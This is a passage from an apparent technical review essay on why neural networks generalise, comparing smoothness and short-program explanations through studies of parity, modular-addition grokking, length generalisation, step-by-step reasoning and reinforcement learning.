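The result was different when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven. Handwritten fours and nines can look alike, but their numbers are five apart, so the output has to change sharply between similar pictures. Learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy on this task, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, as measured by total variation. Ordinary classification showed no such link between accuracy and complexity.

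Teney and colleagues also tested networks on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. Learning a separate function for each input column worked better still, sometimes beating the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some a simple function was best.

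Another test used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label during training. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, so their accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training it still came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

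The largest gains came on arithmetic. Networks trained on modular addition often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after they have fitted the training data. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function, shaped somewhat like a sine wave, reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay essentially disappeared. But some of these networks lost accuracy again with further training, while ReLU networks that had grokked the task did not.

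These results support the claim that a preference for simple functions can be harmful, but complexity is not the whole explanation. On one image dataset, networks with different activation functions had the same complexity but different accuracies. Sine waves suit modular addition because they repeat, and other functions can be just as complex without repeating.

### Transformers tuned to one task

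In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to small transformers. They replaced the activation function and softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, with learned curves. To keep the curves from fitting one particular network, they trained eight networks at once with shared curves and adjusted the curves on separate data. They then froze the curves and trained new transformers from scratch.

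The new transformers learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster than standard transformers with a tuned learning rate. Their results also varied less from one random start to another. On the nested arithmetic, standard transformers fitted the training examples perfectly but still made mistakes on new ones, a problem the new transformers largely solved.

The gains rarely carried over to other tasks. Curves tuned for addition also helped with addition when the digits were written in reverse order, but many other combinations did worse than a standard transformer. Memorising a table, matching brackets, finding an item in a list and adding numbers seem to work best with different designs.

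In part of the 2025 study, by contrast, activation functions transferred well among 22 algorithmic tasks. One function learned on all 22 tasks together reached 61.5% average accuracy, compared with 54.0% for functions learned separately and 19.9% for ReLU. Those tasks were much more alike, since each combined two numbers with a single operation. The 2026 study also tuned each design for one task at a time. A design tuned for all its tasks together might have done better, and the researchers suggest trying this next.

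The effect was weaker for stories, Shakespeare, encyclopedia text and computer code. On short children's stories, the change in accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the standard transformer to the tuned ones ranged from −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on the network's size. Designs tuned on one text dataset worked almost equally well on the others. The gains were relatively larger for code than for ordinary language.

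In these experiments, the standard transformer suited some symbolic tasks better than others, although Premise 4 treats them as one group. It is close to a good design for language and not far from one for code, even though both consist of discrete symbols. It is poorly matched to narrow exact tasks such as addition. No single bias was best for every task, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect, but one model may still be able to do everything well. The transformers tested were tiny by current standards, and a model with a poorly matched bias may only need more data and training time.

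### Adding two real numbers

A network can also fail when the target is perfectly smooth. Klindt (2023), in *Controlling Neural Network Smoothness for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained two-layer networks to add real numbers. The target is x + y, which has no curvature and a constant slope. Two ReLU units can compute it exactly:

x + y = max(0, x + y) − max(0, −x − y)

The trained networks nevertheless failed to learn this structure. They made errors even in the region that the training data covered. The errors were worse in gaps between parts of that region, and worst outside it. Wider networks still failed, and their errors formed complicated patterns.

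Neither a lack of capacity nor a rough target can explain this. The function x + y has no curvature, so by that measure it is as smooth as a function can be. A method that chose the fit with the least curvature would get every sum right after three exact examples that do not lie on a line. These networks must have been biased towards something other than low curvature, which counts against premise 1 in its strongest form.

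Klindt reproduced the pattern of errors with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a new value from known ones and gives nearby values more weight. A setting called the length scale determines how far each known value's influence reaches, so a longer scale gives a smoother function. Suppose the target is f(x) = x, and we know only that f(10) = 10. With a length scale of 1, a standard Gaussian process predicts 0.11 at x = 13. With a length scale of 10, it predicts 9.56, which is closer to 13 but still too low because greater smoothness extends the known value's influence without making the function continue upwards.

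The networks' errors resembled those of Gaussian processes with ever shorter length scales as the test moved away from the training data. Klindt then found that when a network learns a sine wave, the spread of its weights is closely tied to its effective length scale, so an engineer can adjust the smoothness directly. He demonstrates the benefit in recognising handwritten digits, where the adjustment made networks more resistant to small alterations designed to mislead them. Resisting such alterations requires the output to stay nearly constant around a known image, whereas exact addition requires the right slope everywhere. Klindt describes control over smoothness as only a partial remedy.

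### Inputs longer than any in training

Length generalisation, accuracy on sequences longer than any seen in training, is a separate problem from sensitivity. Premise 3's error bound, 2Kd, grows with the distance d from the training data, so a smooth fit may be accurate within the training range and very inaccurate far beyond it.

Transformers can fail to generalise for reasons other than sensitivity. When copying a sequence, each output symbol depends on just one input symbol. But when Teney and colleagues trained transformers in 2026 to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, the standard design failed completely on longer ones.

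One reason is that the standard design learns a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Copying ten symbols takes 21 positions, including the separator, while copying 16 takes 33. The lists for the last 12 positions were never used in training, so they are still essentially random, and smoothness between neighbouring inputs cannot supply the trained values they lack.

An older technique, ALiBi, avoids these lists and instead reduces the attention between two positions as the distance between them grows. It had some success on slightly longer sequences, and learned curves extended that success. However, Teney and colleagues tuned those curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols and tested them on 16 to 20, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

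| Task | Transformer at training lengths | Transformer at greater lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Hard to train | Fails |
| Majority | Learns well | Does well |
| Copying | Learns well | Standard design fails |

For parity, sensitivity makes the length problem worse. In the counting example, an error of 1% does no harm on strings of 20 bits, so training on such strings does little to remove it. The same error gives wrong answers on strings of 200 bits. Hahn and Rofin conclude that a transformer must match an exact solution perfectly to compute parity at every length. Recurrent networks do much better at this because they apply the same rule to each new symbol and do not need to count precisely.

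Networks that imitate classical algorithms, such as those for finding a route through a graph, have had similar trouble. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* that such networks could carry out algorithms on new inputs like those in training, but did significantly worse on larger ones. Later work overcame this for several algorithms. Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* describes networks whose internal representations can take only a fixed, finite set of values. The researchers report that these networks execute the algorithms perfectly, and they can prove that the learned algorithms are correct for every input.

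Restricting a network's internal values to a finite set can help because rounding corrects small errors. If a value should be 1 but comes out as 0.98, the network replaces it with 1 before the next step. Without this correction, an error that grows by 1% per step becomes about seven times as large after 200 steps. Rounding is the opposite of a smooth function, since most small changes to its input have no effect and its output jumps at a few thresholds. It also requires more guidance than ordinary training, because these networks learn from the algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its final answers.

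## How networks come to learn exact rules

Neural networks sometimes learn an exact symbolic rule from examples. If premise 4 is right, smoothness cannot explain these successes. But training might find a new encoding of the symbols in which the rule becomes smooth, and premise 4 would then be wrong for those tasks. On a rival account, training favours short programs, whether or not they are smooth.

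### Modular addition on a circle

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, and modular addition became the standard example. Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps, although its training loss was already close to the minimum.

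Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network computes. Its embeddings show little structure early in training. Around the time the network starts to generalise, the embeddings place the numbers around circles, and later layers use trigonometry to add them.

Adding angles on a circle can compute 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. If we space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around the circle, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Removing a full turn, which is the same as subtracting 7, leaves 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

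The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and the network combines them using a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, because the angle is zero, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. The network therefore uses several circles. Circle 2 doubles every angle and circle 3 triples it, so each circle puts different wrong answers next to the right one.

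| Possible answer | Circle 1 | Circle 2 | Circle 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers, the first circle alone would separate the right answer from its neighbours by only 0.0015, so the extra circles matter even more. Researchers have confirmed the parts of this algorithm by removing them from the network and measuring the effect.

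### What the new encoding explains

Modular addition is a smooth function on the circles. Moving one number a little way round moves the sum by the same angle, and the scores are simple polynomials in the stored cosines and sines. We can find 5 + 4 by interpolation. Since 4 + 4 is 1 and 6 + 4 is 3, the answer should be halfway between them on the circle, at 2. Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about all symbolic tasks.

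But smoothness explains only part of this success, because the network first had to find the circles. *Deep learning as program synthesis* attributes the network's shift away from memorised answers to weight decay, but adds that this explanation may not extend far beyond such small experiments. The circular algorithm is both smoother and shorter than a table of thousands of stored sums, so a preference for either smooth functions or short programs could explain why the network ends up using it instead of the table.

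The new encoding also depends on which numbers appear in training. When the training set contains 30% of the pairs, each number appears in dozens of training pairs, so only the combinations are new at test time. A number that never appeared in training would have no trained position on the circle.

The same algorithm also works for parity, which is addition modulo 2, but there it doesn't help a network interpolate. It places 0 at 0 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees, and the cosine of the total angle is 1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. Neighbours on the first circle are only 3.2 degrees apart when there are 113 numbers, but when there are two, changing any bit moves the total by half a circle, so a bit has no close neighbours from which a network could interpolate.

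Circles can also encode positions in a text. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues of transformers with an encoding designed by engineers, which represents each position as angles on four circles. The angles repeat after 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, so their combination repeats only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps. The transformers could copy strings up to that length.

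### How many weight settings give each function

The short-program account starts instead with which function a network computes when all its weights are set at random. Many settings give the same function. For example, reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the output. The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and a function's prior probability P(f) is the share of random settings that produce it.

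A short argument shows why a complicated function cannot have a large share. At most eight functions can each take up an eighth of all settings, so a three-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. In general, a function with share P needs a label of about log₂(1/P) bits. A program that contains the network's design and the label can reproduce the function. The function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most the length of the label plus a constant c for describing the design, which means that

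P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f))

Each additional bit of complexity halves the largest share of parameter settings that can produce a given function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that random ReLU networks follow a bound of this form when compressed length is used to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. Because this is only an upper bound, it prevents complicated functions from being common but still allows a function with a short program to be rare.

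### Weakening the bias on seven-bit functions

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened this bias to test whether it causes good generalisation. They studied functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. Their networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units. They varied the typical size of the starting weights, since larger weights weaken the bias in tanh networks.

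Each network trained on 64 of the strings until it made no mistakes, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, networks with small starting weights generalised significantly better than networks with weights eight times as large. Both did badly on very complicated targets. Choosing a fitting function at random did no better than guessing on any target.

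Even with the larger weights, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average share. This was still not enough, because there are so many complicated functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a share proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total share. But if the shares fall only as 2^(−K/2), the total for each level grows as 2^(K/2). Functions of complexity 100 then have 2^40 (about a trillion) times the total share of functions of complexity 20.

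Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. Errors were lowest when this limit matched the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further made little difference to the strongly biased networks but steadily increased the errors of random choice.

They also predicted how complex the trained functions would be without following the training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total share by the probability that the most accurate functions at that level would fit all the examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of strings has a 0.9^64 chance, or about 0.1%, of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the trained networks well, which suggests that most of the bias comes from the network's design and starting weights, and that gradient descent adds little.

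These results are good evidence that a bias towards simple functions matters, but not that the relevant simplicity is program length. Larger weights also make a tanh network steeper, so the experiment weakened any preference for smoothness too. Larger weights again led to worse generalisation on images, both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but there Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by the density of the boundaries between classes, which is closer to smoothness than to program length.

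### From bits to real numbers

Critics doubt that we can learn much about networks with continuous inputs from experiments on bit strings. A list of 128 outputs contains no distances between inputs, so its complexity depends on the order in which we write the outputs. Mingard and colleagues compress the outputs in one fixed order.

Suppose we divide the line from 0 to 1 into 128 equal intervals and number them 0 to 127 from left to right. One function is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right, while another alternates between 0 and 1 from each interval to the next. Both lists of outputs compress very well, and if the input is the interval's number in binary, each function copies one digit. But if the network receives the position as a single real number, the alternating function has 127 jumps instead of one, and spectral bias makes it much harder to learn.

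Continuous outputs raise another difficulty, because approximate answers are often good enough. In the earlier example, an exact list of a thousand random post heights takes about 10,000 bits. If we accept errors of up to 12.5 centimetres, four possible heights are enough and the list takes 2,000 bits. A robot's torques also need to be only approximately right. The complexity that matters for control is therefore that of a good approximation, and we need a measure of distance to define one.

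Defenders of the experiments reply that estimating probabilities requires a finite list of functions, and that different measures of complexity usually rank functions similarly. Mingard and colleagues leave the prediction of continuous values to later work. The essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, by a researcher who worked on these questions, also treats the choice of measure as unsettled. It suggests that fully connected networks favour functions that small circuits of logic gates can compute. Parity is hard to reconcile with this suggestion, because a chain of 29 small circuits, each combining the result so far with one more bit, computes the parity of 30 bits, yet gradient descent fails to learn it. Defenders would have to show that a large share of weight settings compute parity and that gradient descent merely fails to find them.

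The essay also argues that having many redundant weights does not by itself favour simple functions. It compares a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of digits, to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. The network generalises well, but we would expect the polynomial to generalise badly. The difference must come from how each model turns its weights into functions.

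### Training as a search for programs

Furman's essay extends the short-program account to deep learning in general. Furman hypothesises that training searches for simple programs that explain the data, using "program" to mean a computation built from simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs, as logic gates do. A lookup table for modular addition and the circular algorithm are different programs in this sense, even though they can give identical answers.

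The essay's main example besides modular addition is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020. Its early units respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones to shapes such as eyes or wheels. Units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues connect strongly to one that responds to dog heads. The network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

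This is good evidence that networks can learn structured procedures, but not that training prefers short ones. A hierarchy of image features can also be smooth at every stage. The random-label experiments are likewise consistent with a preference for either short programs or smooth functions. Furman explains them by pointing out that a fairly short program can describe the true labels of photographs, while random labels require something like a lookup table. But random labels also require a jagged function, so a preference for smoothness predicts the same result.

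The essay presents the idea as a hypothesis and describes two gaps in it. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so as the weights for one program gradually change into those for another, there is no obvious point at which the program changes. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which uses only local slopes, could find short programs among exponentially many candidates. One reader comments below the essay that a network's architecture and training data also affect generalisation in ways that a universal preference for short programs does not explain.

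Complete accounts of what a network computes remain rare. Furman argues that this does not refute the hypothesis, because researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Neuroscientists who recorded the voltages of single transistors in a games console would not find its program in those recordings either. The comparison is fair, but the argument makes the hypothesis harder to test, because without an independent way to recognise a program, almost any network could contain a hidden one.

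### Sums with thousands of digits

Some of the most accurate networks work through a problem in many small steps. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small controllers to do arithmetic on a grid of cells, like a pupil using squared paper. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol in it, and then moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. Its memory is a list of numbers h, and the symbol x in the cell determines which table A[x] updates it:

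new h = A[x] × h

Two more tables score the possible symbols and moves, and the controller writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. The controller learned from recordings of a hand-written program that followed the schoolbook method. The recordings contained everything the program read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state.

The training numbers had at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. Binary addition required only 25 recordings, while decimal multiplication required 10,000. Several controllers made no errors when adding 5,000-digit numbers and multiplying 1,000-digit numbers, the longest that Papazov and colleagues tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 steps. Papazov and colleagues report that transformers with specially formatted inputs and written working reach only two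 to seven times the training length.

Not every run succeeded. Results varied with the step-size schedule used in training, and further training did not always help. In one variant, the controller's memory holds probabilities. When Papazov and colleagues made that memory larger than necessary, five of six configurations reached the limit on binary addition, as did five of six on binary multiplication. But this variant could not fit even small sets of decimal examples.

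Correct answers on short sums do not guarantee correct answers on long ones. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller that gets every binary addition of up to three digits right but stops too early on longer sums. It needs 14 internal states, while the schoolbook program needs 11. For multiplication, a similar wrong controller needs 38 states and the schoolbook program needs 32. The larger trained controllers had enough memory for these wrong methods, yet most of them learned to handle long inputs. This is consistent with a preference for shorter programs, but the comparison covers only these wrong methods, and the researchers do not settle what causes the preference.

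The same approach also produced a general-purpose controller with 4,335 weights that runs whatever program is written on the grid. After training on 75 recordings of five programs with inputs of up to five symbols, it ran those programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols.

Papazov and colleagues extracted explicit lists of rules from trained controllers. In eight cases, GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote proofs that the rules are correct for inputs of every length, and the researchers checked them. The proofs apply to the networks only under extra assumptions, such as a limit on how far the numbers in h can drift.

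The set-up supplies much of the solution. The grid provides unlimited memory, and the recordings break the task into steps. Choosing the highest-scoring symbol removes small errors before they reach the grid, as rounding does. The controller only has to learn what to do in a limited number of situations, which recur however long the numbers are.

### Reversing a million symbols

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes networks that also learn from inputs and answers alone but have a more elaborate built-in memory. Reversing a string shows why the form of memory matters. A learner that stores each symbol under its position encounters positions it wasn't trained on when the strings get longer, as the standard transformers did when copying. A learner could instead keep a counter that goes up for every symbol it receives and down for every symbol it outputs. It would then look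 up what it stored when the counter last had the same reading, which only requires checking whether two readings match. For strings of bits, this method involves only eight situations, all of which occur in strings of length two.

The networks have three such counters. Each has five rings, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, that advance together, so a combination repeats only after 2,310 steps. Training adjusts a controller that moves the counters and receives the stored records but not the readings.

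The experiments used 15 tasks, with training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of 41 to 500. A run counted as extrapolating if its average accuracy on the longer strings was at least 99%.

| Network | Runs that fitted the training lengths | Runs that extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with counters | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |

The LSTMs extrapolated only on tasks that need no growing memory. The networks with counters also solved five tasks that neither of the other network types did, including reversal and binary addition. But on another five tasks, including multiplication and sorting, none of their runs fitted even the training lengths. The transformers were very small, with five layers, so the comparison does not measure what current language models can do.

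Because the controller never receives the counter readings, the researchers could replace the counters after training. A controller trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols then reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake, using rings with 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions. Training on short examples did not always produce the right rule, though. Networks trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols learned a method that worked for short sums but made more and more mistakes in the higher digits of long ones. Training on sums of up to 20 symbols almost eliminated these mistakes.

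The counters' readings start out blurred so that gradient descent can adjust the controller, and they gradually become exact during training. A blurred match is strong for nearby readings and weak for distant ones, so similar readings retrieve similar records. When the readings stayed blurred, every run still fitted the training data, but accuracy on the tasks that need memory fell to between 48% and 71% on strings of length 500. This smoothness made training possible, but the network needed exact readings to follow the rule on long strings.

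Premise 3's error bound is almost irrelevant to these successes. If short strings already contain every situation the controller will meet, those situations are at zero distance from the training data, and the controller's smoothness makes no difference. Neither set of experiments shows that an ordinary network would discover such a procedure without the built-in memory.

### Targets that would separate the two accounts

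A test of whether a network has found an encoding in which the rule is smooth has to limit what counts as an encoding. Otherwise every successful network would pass, because the answer is always easy to read off its last hidden layer. A positive result is informative only if the encoding is much simpler than the rule, for instance because it treats each symbol separately, as an embedding does.

With that restriction, multiplying a function by parity gives a useful test. For the majority of 11 bits, with outputs written as 1 and −1, the multiplication raises the average sensitivity from 2.71 to 8.29 but makes the program only about a line longer. If training favours short programs regardless of smoothness, a network should need about as many examples to learn the product as to learn majority alone. If it favours smooth functions, the product should be much harder to learn. Encoding each bit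 separately cannot help, because a bit has only two values. The experiments on sensitive functions suggest that the product would be much harder for a standard transformer to learn.

Copying binary numbers provides another test. Suppose a fully connected network is trained to copy them using only odd examples, which all end in 1. "Copy every digit" is a shorter program than "copy every digit except the last, and always write 1 there", but the second is smoother because its last digit doesn't depend on the input. Such networks generally fail to copy even numbers correctly, which favours the smoothness account.

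Cryptography provides short programs that no practical training method can learn. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but without its secret key no fast method can tell its outputs from random ones. In the discussion below his essay, Furman accepts that gradient descent cannot learn such functions in a reasonable time, since doing so would break the cryptography. An ideal learner that compared all possible programs would find them. The short-program account therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that training favours short programs that gradient descent can find.

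A network that reads one bit at a time can learn parity because very short strings contain all four combinations of the parity so far and the next bit. A better test of the two accounts would use a network that has to process the whole string at once. If that network learned the product of majority and parity from a small share of the possible strings, a preference for smoothness could not explain its success, even with a learned encoding for each bit.

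## Step-by-step reasoning and open-ended tasks

The parity of a 1,000-bit string has a sensitivity of 1,000, but a person would work it out one bit at a time, going from left to right and keeping a running parity. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new value depends on only two bits, the previous running parity and the next bit of the string. Language models can do the same by writing out intermediate results, called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, before the answer.

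A network that writes out its steps has to learn to produce the next symbol from the text so far, rather than the answer from the whole string. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can perform, the sensitivity of each step then stays below a fixed limit, however long the string is. When they trained a transformer to write running parities, small changes to its weights did little harm even on strings of about 300 bits.

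Each step computes the parity of two bits. This function is not smooth, since it is as sensitive as a function of two bits can be. But short strings already contain all four possible inputs, so the network doesn't need to interpolate. The remaining difficulty is finding the right two symbols among hundreds.

### Errors in a long chain

Errors accumulate when a network works in steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With running parities, a mistake reverses every later value until another mistake reverses them back. The final answer is therefore right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. For a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 steps right, the network can make only about one mistake per 100,000 steps on average.

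A robot's small deviations can grow at every step, whereas a network that writes a definite 0 or 1 removes slight inaccuracies, as rounding does. But once the network has written a wrong symbol, it needs a way to detect and correct it.

### How intermediate results help training

Without intermediate results, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits belong to a secret subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that intermediate results can solve this problem. Suppose the subset has eight bits, each written as 1 or −1. We can multiply them in pairs, multiply the four products in pairs, and then multiply the last two. This gives seven results, the last of which is the parity.

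Kim and Suzuki score the network on all of these results. During training they also give it the correct earlier results at each step, a method called teacher forcing. With enough examples, a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient update.

The update works because an intermediate result multiplied by its own two inputs always equals 1. With the wrong pair, the product is 1 about as often as −1, so its average over 100,000 examples is typically within about 0.003 of zero. The gradient therefore points clearly to the right pair. For a subset of 32 bits out of 64, the network chooses among a few thousand pairs at each step, rather than among about 1.8 billion billion possible subsets.

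Kim and Suzuki tested four versions of this network on 64-bit strings:

- One version ran the network repeatedly but scored only the final answer. It learned nothing useful, so the extra computation did not help by itself.
- Another scored every intermediate result but used the network's own earlier outputs. It improved on the intermediate results, but errors accumulated and the final answers never got better.
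- The version with teacher forcing solved the task.
- The last version blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced informative results. It also solved the task, one level of pairs at a time.

Kim and Suzuki gave the network a lot of help. They built in a rule that turns the average of two bits into their product, and the labels showed how to divide the problem.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, compare upper limits on the error for computing the parity of a whole string with and without intermediate steps. The limit grows in proportion to the string's length with intermediate steps, and exponentially without them. Both limits assume an idealised learner whose solution is at least as flat, and has weights at least as small, as one they built by hand. The exponential limit doesn't prove that the error itself grows that quickly.

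They suggest that a self-driving car would be unreliable if it had to combine many conditions in one step, because such a decision has a high polynomial degree. But degree is a poor guide to how hard it is to combine conditions. A function that outputs 1 only if every condition holds has the highest possible degree, yet a single attention head can compute it by looking for a condition that fails.

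### Which steps a network needs

The single-attention-head example comes from *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies how short a chain of thought can be in a simplified transformer whose attention heads each read just one position at a time. It proves that for parity, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string.

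The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend only to those bits. If the chain is short enough, this determines every written step, and therefore the answer, while most of the string can still vary. But changing any one bit changes the string's parity, so no short chain can compute it. The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, which spread their attention over many positions.

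Experiments with trained transformers gave a similar result. On strings of up to 500 bits, the networks still succeeded when Amiri and colleagues left out every second running parity, or two out of every three, but not when the gaps were much longer. Rows of dots in place of the running parities helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits. The dots gave the network more time to compute but contained no intermediate results.

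Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, reach a related conclusion about scratchpads whose contents are not supervised during training. They prove that, on one version of a task about loops in a network of links, an ordinary transformer cannot efficiently learn to do better than chance, with or without such a scratchpad. Scratchpads with well-chosen steps do help. In their best design, each new entry depends only on the previous one and the relevant part of the input. A transformer trained this way to compute the parity of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits. This is an improvement, but a far smaller one than that of the controllers, which learned from short sums to add 5,000-digit numbers.

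Steps also help less when different examples take them in different orders. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a transformer learned parities of subsets of 100 bits from worked examples. The number of examples it needed hardly depended on the size of the subset when every example combined the bits in the same order, but grew almost in proportion to that size when each example used a random order. Human writing is more like the random-order case, since people solve the same problem in many ways.

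The steps can also be lists of numbers inside the model instead of words or symbols. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model first on the parity of one bit, then of two, and so on. The model's internal list of numbers at the end of each phase becomes an extra input for the next, so the model only has to combine that list with one new bit. This worked much better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the extra inputs. The researchers didn't specify what the lists should contain, but they did divide the problem into steps by choosing the sequence of tasks.

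### Rewarding correct answers

Most text on the internet gives answers without full working. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this with parities of 50 bits. In one experiment, 25% of the training examples contained every running parity and the other 75% gave only the answer. A transformer trained to predict the next token learned the long examples well but did no better than chance on the short ones.

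When the model chose each token at random according to its own probabilities, it wrote out the steps 25% of the time and was always right when it did. Otherwise it guessed, and half of those guesses were right, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. When it always chose the most probable next token, it never wrote out the steps, so its accuracy stayed at about 50% even after roughly ten million examples.

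Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning and rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after relatively few further examples, and the answers grew from one symbol to 50. Long answers are always right and short ones only half the time, so if 25% of the model's answers are long, 40% of its correct answers are long. If the model trains on its own correct answers, it will write long ones 40% of the time. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so the share rises to 57% in the next round.

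After writing the first symbol, the model is more likely to continue than to stop if the share of long answers exceeds one third, because only half of the short guesses begin with that symbol. In this idealised calculation, one round of training is enough to pass that threshold if the share starts at 25%. If only one example in a thousand showed the steps, it would take nine rounds.

In this account, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more common but does not create them. The data must already contain some worked examples, and the model must learn from them first. When Tsilivis and colleagues started the rewards too early, the answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct. They saw similar effects when they trained a small model on multiplication and Llama models on school and competition mathematics.

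The reward does not have to change gradually with the answer. For a model that generates answers at random, the basic rule is

gradient of the expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the answer)

The average is taken over the model's own answers. Only the log-probability needs a gradient with respect to the weights, so similar answers can earn different rewards, such as 1 for "12" and 0 for "13". However, the method needs some successes to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, nearly all its attempts earn the same reward of zero.

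### Search and proof checkers

Search uses the same kind of score when the model is answering a question. Suppose a model has a 37% chance of completing a long calculation without a mistake, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct result. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 99%. A checker that can test each step helps even more. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps, and gets one more try whenever the checker rejects a step, would complete 1,000 steps correctly 99.9% of the time.

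Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the model misunderstands the problem, it may repeat the same mistake every time.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid, so the checker's output is not a smooth function of the text. The checker is still an excellent source of rewards, because a random string of symbols will almost never pass as a proof, whereas a guess at a parity is right half the time.

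A search through many possible solutions, like Chollet's search for programs, usually needs a network to guide it by estimating which partial solutions are promising. The network has to make these estimates for partial solutions it has never seen, so its inductive bias matters again. The final check can still catch wrong solutions, but if the network rejects the right branch, the search may never return to it.

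### A proposal to measure the smoothness of text

*On Semantic Smoothness and the Stages of Learning* (Mathiesen-Dreyfus, 2026) proposes that smoothness determines how much a model can learn from next-token prediction alone. The paper is a preliminary draft from Gimle Labs, a Paris company with a stake in the argument. The author's blog post about the paper, *The Smoothness Hypothesis* (Erik, 2026), presents the company's product Asgard, a formal language for dynamical systems, as an application of the idea.

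The proposed measure considers every way of changing one token of a text:

sensitivity of a text = largest change in meaning from any one-token edit

The sensitivity of a field, such as ordinary language or computer code, is the average sensitivity of the texts that people actually write in it. Mathiesen-Dreyfus argues that if this average is low, a model that predicts tokens well must also learn much of their meaning. If it is high, the model needs more training on signals that depend on meaning, such as the result of running a program.

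| Field | Sensitivity | Gain from next-token prediction | Gain from reinforcement learning or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Low | High | Low |
| Code | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Theorem proving | High | Low | High |
| Protein structure | High | Low | Medium |
| Dynamical systems | Very high | Low | High |

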